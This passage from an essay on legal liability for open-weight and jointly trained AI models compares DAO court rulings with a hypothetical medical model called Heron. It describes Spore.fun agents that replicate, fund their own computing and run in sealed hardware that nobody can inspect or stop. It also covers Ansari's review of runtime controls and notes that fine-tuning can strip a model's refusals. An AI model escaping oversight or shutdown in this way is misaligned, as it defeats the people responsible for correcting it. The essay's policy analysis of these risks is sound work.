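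A lag like this weakens the case for restricting publishers in a single country, because foreign developers would fill the gap within months. Caution would still be useful, though. If a closed model turned out to be very good at finding flaws in banking software, six months would give banks time to repair many of them. The lag also does not help justify a company's decision to be the first to publish a dangerous ability, since no competitor had already made it available.

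### Liability for misuse, or protection from it

Some people would go further and make publishers liable for foreseeable misuse, including by people who modify the model. SB 1047 went partway. Its supporters wanted developers to take reasonable care to keep their models, and many modified versions of them, from causing catastrophic harm. The publisher is often the last party that could have prevented the harm, and usually has more money than the person who misused the model.

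Opponents answer that a general-purpose model is a tool, and that courts do not normally hold toolmakers liable for other people's crimes, as in the Uniswap investors' failed suit. They also worry that liability would stop smaller developers from publishing models. Mozilla's report describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language, and a public consortium in Switzerland that released its model's weights, data and code. A large company could insure itself against lawsuits over strangers' misuse, but a broadcaster probably could not.

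The toolmaker argument is persuasive when a publisher had no particular reason to expect harm. It is much weaker if the publisher released the weights after its own tests showed that the model would give expert help with a chemical weapon. A court could accept the argument in the first case and reject it in the second, much as Judge Failla treated the developers of Uniswap and Tornado Cash differently.

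Others want a safe harbor, a rule protecting developers who meet certain conditions from lawsuits. Europe already has something similar for noncommercial open-source software. In the United States, Senator Lummis introduced a bill in 2025 that would have protected AI developers from some civil claims over professionals' use of their products if the developers published technical information about those products. The same exchange could work for open models, though the bill was not specifically about them. Ana and Ben would know in advance which tests to run and what to publish, and lawsuits over Omar's app could not bankrupt them.

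The main objection to a safe harbor for Ana and Ben is that it would leave the customer with the hospital bill if Omar is anonymous or broke. A developer that had met the published conditions would also have little reason to look for dangers those conditions did not mention. Requiring real testing, and denying protection to a developer who ignored the results, would reduce this second problem. The customer would still need another source of compensation, such as an insurance fund.

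Legislators can also regulate the people who run models instead of those who publish them. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor or control a model in use and found that fifteen rely on technology that companies already have in production. For example, a hosting company can check who its customers are or cut off a user who asks for help with an attack. Fine-tuning can remove a model's own refusals, but it doesn't remove these controls because they are outside the weights. However, Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a government with advanced capabilities, and they are much less effective when people run open-weight models on their own machines.

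## Applying the DAO rulings to a jointly trained AI model

Hu and Rong expect ordinary law to fail against decentralized AI. They argue that every major AI governance framework assumes that a known person or company runs the system and can change it. This assumption does not hold if no known party runs the system (an accountability gap) or if no one can change it (an incapacitation gap). They would therefore build rules into the networks that AI systems run on, so that forbidden actions fail. The DAO cases support their argument about the incapacitation gap more than their argument about the accountability gap.

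### The two gaps in the DAO cases

In the most extreme form of the accountability gap, there is no developer to punish or operator to compel. None of the DAOs that reached court was such a case, since each had at least some founders who had worked on it in public.

These cases are a biased sample, though, because victims need someone to sue, and they might never file a lawsuit if a project's founders had always been anonymous. The Uniswap investors were close to that position, since they never found the issuers of their fraudulent tokens. The cases show that a project can call itself leaderless and still have people a court can reach, but not how many projects have no such people.

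The record on stopping a system is closer to what Hu and Rong describe. But they treat either gap as enough to defeat governance by rules addressed to people. That is too strong if the aim is to reduce harm, since use of Tornado Cash fell after the US sanctions.

Hu and Rong cite research on that fall, which they attribute to companies that obeyed the sanctions. They argue that an AI system may not need such companies. Their main example is Spore.fun, a project in which AI agents issue their own tokens, pay for their own computing and launch "offspring" once their tokens are worth enough. The agents run inside sealed hardware, so even the people who launched them cannot inspect or stop them. An AI system can also move when a government pressures its hosts, as Bitcoin miners did after China banned mining in 2021.

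The reply is a useful warning about what people could build, but Spore.fun's agents still need someone to buy their tokens and someone to rent them machines. If either group lost interest, or a government banned what it does, the agents would have trouble paying for computing. Many small suppliers are harder to regulate than one large company, but most of them are people who have bank accounts and would have something to lose by breaking the law.

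A legal entity doesn't solve everything either. Some scholars have proposed an "algorithmic corporation", a company that humans own and AIs operate. Hu and Rong think this would give plaintiffs someone to sue, but the owners would be unable to switch the AIs off. The same criticism applies to a DAO's legal wrapper.

### Rules built into the network

Hu and Rong describe two draft Ethereum standards to show how a network could enforce rules by itself. One creates a register of AI agents, and unregistered agents cannot build a reputation or be found by customers. The other holds a customer's payment until an evaluator confirms the agent has done the job.

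Suppose a network pays the owners of computers to run a medical model. The network's program could release each payment only after an evaluator confirmed that the computer was running a version that had passed a safety test. Someone running an older, dangerous version would earn nothing, and regulators would not need to identify that person.

These standards cover only agents that use them. Anyone who has downloaded the medical model can run it at home without paying, and an agent can move to a blockchain with looser rules.

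Hu and Rong consider legitimacy the central ethical challenge of their proposal. Voters can replace the legislators who authorize a building code requiring fire exits, but nobody elected the programmers who would choose the medical network's safety test. Hu and Rong therefore require legitimate authority behind the rules, a way to challenge and revise them, a clear explanation of what they do, and safeguards against domination by any one group. Token votes meet these conditions poorly because large holders dominate the voting and few people take part.

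If people can revise the rules, a court can order anyone who can change the safety test to do so, and ordinary law still works. If nobody can revise them, a mistake in the test is permanent, and Tornado Cash's users have learned how harmful that can be. Hu and Rong partly accept this, and expect governments to put pressure on a smaller group of people further upstream, such as chipmakers and blockchain developers. Their proposal therefore still depends on the law, but different people would receive the orders.

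### A $20 million judgment against the project

Suppose five developers in California train a language model called Heron, which has 70 billion parameters, or weights, about as many as Covenant-72B. The project pays two hundred contributors in governance tokens for supplying the hardware, and it also sells tokens to the public. Clinics pay to use Heron, the fees go into a treasury worth $10 million, and token holders vote on how to spend it. The developers hold the administrator keys, which control the treasury and the paid service. They have also published the weights.

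The developers release an update without testing it properly, and Heron starts recommending the wrong doses of a common drug. Patients are injured, and a court awards them $20 million.

**Whom can they sue?** The patients have a good argument that Heron is a partnership, because its token holders control a business that charges fees. *Section 16307* of the California Corporations Code (2023) lets them sue a partnership in its own name and any of its partners in the same case. If the partnership argument fails, they can argue that Heron is an unincorporated association, which Chhabria also mentioned as a fallback for Lido. But they cannot rely on the federal rule that helped the CFTC, because negligence is usually a state-law claim.

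Notifying the defendant is easy while the developers are known. The patients can have the court papers delivered to all five and ask the judge to approve a post on Heron's forum as well.

The developers are the most obvious people to pay the damages, because they skipped the tests. According to a comment on the uniform partnership rules published by the Maine Legislature, creditors can go directly after a partner who is independently liable as the main wrongdoer, without first exhausting the partnership's assets. But five programmers are unlikely to have $20 million, so the patients will look for defendants with more money.

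If Heron had paid its 200 contributors in dollars, they would look like suppliers, much like a company that rents out servers. Because it paid them in tokens, the bZx ruling would make each of them a possible partner. Under the theory in the Lido case, a contributor who earned a tenth of a percent of the tokens probably would not count as a partner, because so few votes rarely change an outcome.

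Ruth, a retired engineer who bought 2 percent of the tokens, is in more danger. In Lido's vote to hire lawyers, the proposal needed only about 5 percent of the tokens to pass. With a similar turnout at Heron, Ruth would have about 40 percent of the votes cast. If she also advises the developers, a judge could well decide that she takes a meaningful part in the business.

A court could order the developers to shut down the paid service, which they can do the same day with their keys. They cannot disable copies of the faulty weights that clinics have already downloaded. A warning might persuade most clinics to stop using those copies, because clinics have patients and licenses to protect.

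### What a 2 percent holder could owe

Section 16306 of the California Corporations Code (2024) makes partners jointly and severally liable unless the creditor agrees or the law provides otherwise, so Ruth's 2 percent stake does not reduce what the patients can claim from her. Two other rules would leave her much better off.

| Rule | Most that Ruth could owe | What the patients could collect |
|---|---|---|
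| Joint and several liability | $20 million | All $20 million, if Ruth or another partner has the money |
| Proportionate share | $400,000 (2 percent of $20 million) | The treasury, plus a share from each holder they can find |
| Legal wrapper | Nothing beyond the value of her tokens | The treasury's $10 million |

Ruth's legal exposure is $20 million, but she might pay less in practice. As in the Ooki case, the patients would need a separate judgment against her and would normally have to collect from the treasury first, leaving her $10 million to pay. However, the same California rules let a judge skip that step if the partnership clearly cannot cover the debt, as is the case with a $10 million treasury and a $20 million debt.

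The treasury may also shrink if it consists mostly of Heron's own tokens, because their price will probably fall once the patients win. If the treasury lost 60 percent of its value, it would hold $4 million, leaving $16 million for Ruth to pay.

She could then ask the other partners to reimburse her. Chhabria noted that the investment firms could do the same if they had to pay Lido's debts. Section 16807 of the California Corporations Code requires partners to settle their accounts, including losses, when the business closes. If Ruth pays $10 million and the partners share losses by token holdings, her own share is $200,000 and the others owe her $9.8 million. She can collect only from partners she can identify, and she may know most of them only by their blockchain addresses.

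Proportionate liability would move that problem from Ruth to the patients. If they could identify the holders of only 30 percent of the tokens, those holders would owe $3 million of the $10 million that the treasury could not cover, and the patients would not recover the other $7 million.

Ruth may also invoke the rule that protects new partners from older debts, but it can be unclear when an AI project incurs an obligation. Suppose the developers chose faulty training data in 2027, Ruth bought her tokens in 2028, and the model injured patients in 2029 because of that data. She would argue that the careless act came before she joined. The patients would reply that the project owed them nothing until it hurt them, and they would probably have the better argument.

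### Four ways to run the project

In the version above, token holders govern Heron. The patients' prospects change a great deal if someone else does.

If a company runs Heron, the patients sue the company and do not need the DAO rulings. Ruth is a shareholder and loses only her investment. The developers are still liable for their own carelessness, though the company or its insurer would usually pay. A company with only $10 million would leave the patients no better off than a DAO with a wrapper, but they would know whom to sue. The decentralized runs so far have been closest to this version, since a company coordinated each of the main ones.

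If Heron is a volunteer project with no profits, tokens or votes, it is very hard to call it a partnership. It may still be an unincorporated association, although people who only lend a computer to a shared project might not count as members. California protects members of a nonprofit association from owing its debts "solely by reason of being" members, in a section quoted in a California Law Revision Commission memo. But *Section 18620* of the California Corporations Code keeps members liable for harm caused by their own wrongful conduct, and the Commission intended courts to read "tortious conduct" broadly, to include negligence. Under *Section 18630*, a judge can also hold the people who control an association responsible, as courts sometimes do with a company's controlling owners.

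A volunteer who lent a graphics card is therefore fairly safe from liability, but one who released the faulty update is not. This divides the blame sensibly but does little to compensate the patients, because a volunteer project is unlikely to have a treasury and its developers may have only their savings.

In the last version, anonymous developers have put Heron on a network whose rules nobody can change. The patients might serve notice online and win a default judgment, but they would have no one to collect from and no one the court could order to stop. Ruth may be safer here than under token votes, because it is harder to say that the holders run a business together if they cannot manage anything. A court could still reach the companies that host the weights or exchange the network's tokens for dollars.

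This version is less likely during training than afterward. In the runs so far, people had to step in to adjust the training schedule or return to an earlier checkpoint, which would be impossible with an unchangeable program. A finished model needs less intervention, although nobody could repair Heron's dosing errors on such a network.

| Ruling | Where it applies to Heron | Where it gives out |
|---|---|---|
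| Ooki DAO, 2022 and 2023 | Token holders vote and control the keys, so the patients can sue them as a group and give notice online | Nobody holds keys, or the volunteers never joined a group |
| bZx DAO, 2023 | Heron is a business and every token holder may be a partner, including contributors | Heron has no tokens or does not seek a profit |
| Lido DAO, 2024 | Ruth and other large holders take part in running the business | Small or silent holders, and volunteers without votes |
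| Tornado Cash sanctions, 2024 | Somebody can change Heron's programs, so the government may be able to treat them as property | Nobody can change them, or the case is about negligence instead of sanctions |
| Uniswap, 2023 to 2026 | Strangers misuse a general-purpose model, and its developers want the case dismissed | The developers ran the service themselves and their own carelessness caused the harm |

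### Where the comparison with DAOs breaks down

The Ooki case rested on a duty to register, so the CFTC had to show that the DAO ran a certain kind of trading platform without registering, but not that any customer lost money. Training a model the size of Heron requires no similar registration in the United States, and Heron is far below the thresholds in California's and New York's AI laws. A regulator that objected to Heron might therefore have no rule to enforce, and the patients would have to prove carelessness.

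Samuels also had less to prove in the Lido case than the patients would. He sued under a securities provision that does not require a buyer to show that the seller's conduct caused the purchase. Chhabria let the claim proceed even though Samuels had not alleged that he saw Lido's posts. A patient suing for negligence would have to show that Heron's advice led to the wrong dose and that the dose caused the injury.

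The bZx case is the closest match because it was about negligence. According to Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack*, the users claimed that the partners had a duty to supervise the developers' security. Heron's patients could make the same claim about testing. But the court allowed the bZx users to sue for money they had deposited with the platform, whereas a patient may never have heard of Heron, and the clinic's doctor may have approved the dose.

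Even under the bZx ruling, a partnership requires a for-profit business. Heron charges clinics, so it would have trouble denying that it is one, even if it has never paid its token holders anything. A project that trains a model for research and gives it away has a much better defense. The partnership cases may therefore not apply to many people who share computing power for AI training, particularly if they receive no tokens.

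Harm from a model is also harder to trace than a stolen deposit. The bZx victims knew what they had put in, and a blockchain records where money goes. A patient's lawyer would need to know which version of Heron the clinic used, what the doctor typed, and whether the clinic had modified the model. If the model ran on the clinic's own computers, the developers would have no record of the conversation. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Local AI Governance*, says that misuse of locally run models is "difficult to track and trace", and that evidence about it is therefore limited.

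It may also be impossible to trace the fault to one contributor, because in a run like Covenant-72B's, a program averages the work of many contributors in each round. Treating the project as a group helps the patients, because they can show that Heron was careless without showing whose computer introduced the error. They lose that advantage in the volunteer version, where they have to prove what a particular person did.

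### Legal wrappers

Lawyers still recommend that DAOs use a wrapper, meaning a formal legal entity, as Hoppe (2026) did in November in *What Are the Legal Risks of Running a DAO*. Wyoming offers two types of entity designed for DAOs.

Since 2021 a DAO has been able to register in Wyoming as a limited liability company. Such a company can pay profits to its members, so this form would suit Heron if its investors expect a return. Wyoming requires the company's smart contracts to be upgradable, so somebody should be able to change them if a court orders it.

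The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024) created the other form, which is available to groups of at least 100 members with a common nonprofit purpose. The act took effect on July 1, 2024, according to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Unincorporated nonprofit DAO's* (2024). The association is legally separate from its members and can sue, own property and run a business. It must spend any profits on its purpose and cannot pay dividends. However, it can pay reasonable compensation, even for voting, and can buy back tokens if its rules allow, so some money may still reach token holders.

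Heron's 200 contributors would not necessarily satisfy the minimum. Under the act, only people who can help choose the association's administrators or shape its policies are members, so contributors without votes don't count. Losing members later is less of a problem. The Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Unincorporated nonprofit associations-amendments* explains that under changes passed in 2026, an association that falls below 100 members can automatically become an ordinary nonprofit association.

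Both forms would protect Ruth, but neither would protect the developers from claims over their own careless testing. Under the nonprofit act, a person is not liable "merely because" of being a member or administrator, so other grounds for liability remain.

Large DAOs have begun to use the nonprofit form. Uniswap's token holders voted in 2025 to adopt it, and the proposal set aside $16.5 million worth of tokens for taxes and legal defense. The vote is good evidence that a group with thousands of members can agree on a legal structure, but weaker evidence that a small AI project could afford one, since Uniswap had one of the largest treasuries of any DAO.

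A group outside Wyoming can probably use these forms too, but its home state's courts may have to decide how far to respect them. California has no equivalent. *Is A DAO A General Partnership, Unincorporated Association, Or Nothing At All?* reports that a legislator there proposed one, but the bill died.

The cost of a wrapper falls mainly on the injured. If Heron had one, its patients would get $10 million from the project instead of $20 million, and less if the tokens lost value. In return for the wrapper's protection, legislators could require Heron to carry $10 million of liability insurance. The treasury and the policy together would then cover the patients' award. Matsumura and Hopkins mention an insurance product that their own firm, Fenwick, developed for DAOs. It resembles the insurance that companies buy for their directors, but it also covers investors and voters. It would protect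 Ruth, but only a policy that pays for harm to outsiders would make up the patients' shortfall.

### A named person and duties on hosts

A foundation that funds AI training, or a website that hosts models, could require each project to name a responsible person or organization. The nonprofit act already lets an association appoint an agent to receive court papers, for a filing fee of $5. The appointment is voluntary, though, and the agent's only role is to accept the papers. A useful rule would also require the named party to have the power to pause the service and enough money or insurance to pay a claim.

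Without those powers, the named person could become what the scholar Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control. Hu and Rong raise this worry about the human owners of an algorithmic corporation. The requirement would also keep out developers with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as those in countries that censor AI.

Regulators can also place duties on the companies around a project. For Heron, an order like the one in the Ooki case could cover the sites that distribute the weights, the cloud companies that run them for clinics, and the exchanges where the tokens trade. This works in all four versions, including the anonymous one, because regulators can identify these companies no matter who runs Heron.

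These duties may lead cautious companies to block too much. A hosting site that faces a fine for carrying a dangerous model, and earns nothing from carrying a safe one, has a reason to remove both. Sokhansanj describes lawful uses that this would harm, such as hospitals running models on their own computers to remove patients' names from radiology reports. The duties also don't affect copies that people already have. An order to remove one faulty version of Heron would do less damage than a general duty to prevent misuse, and would be easier for a host to follow.

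### Safe harbors and the fear of liability

Sokhansanj also proposes liability safe harbors suited to locally run AI. For joint training, a legislature could protect anyone who ran the project's published software unchanged, held no administrator keys and had less than, say, 1 percent of the votes. Most of Heron's 200 contributors would qualify, but Ruth would not. The legislature could still cap her liability at her proportionate share of $400,000.

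The patients would lose little if the law protected the contributors, since few contributors could pay a large judgment. But investors would have a reason to exploit the 1 percent limit. A fund with 6 percent of the tokens could split them among seven accounts and claim that each belonged to a small contributor, so the law would have to add up the tokens in accounts under common control. The protection should also exclude anyone who knowingly submitted harmful updates.

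The case for a safe harbor is stronger if fear of liability keeps people away, but the evidence that it does is mostly opinion. Eric Goldman's blog predicts that exposure to old debts would discourage people from buying tokens. Miles Jennings and David Kerr, in remarks reproduced in the P2P Foundation's *Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act*, say the partnership theory would probably be a "death knell for decentralized governance". They were promoting Wyoming's nonprofit form as the solution, and Jennings's firm was a defendant in the Lido case.

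The actions of DAOs are somewhat better evidence. No member of Ooki DAO came to court to defend it, and Uniswap's holders were willing to spend millions of dollars on a legal wrapper and related costs. Both suggest that members take the risk seriously, though neither shows that fewer people joined or voted because of it.

In section 24001.5 of the California Corporations Code (2009), the legislature found that volunteers had been reluctant to serve as directors and officers of nonprofit medical associations because they thought their personal assets were at risk. It also blamed the cost and scarcity of insurance. Directors of a medical association have more responsibility than someone who lends a graphics card, but they also know far more about what they are agreeing to. A contributor to Heron who learned only after the judgment that tokens could make her a partner could not have been deterred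 by that risk.
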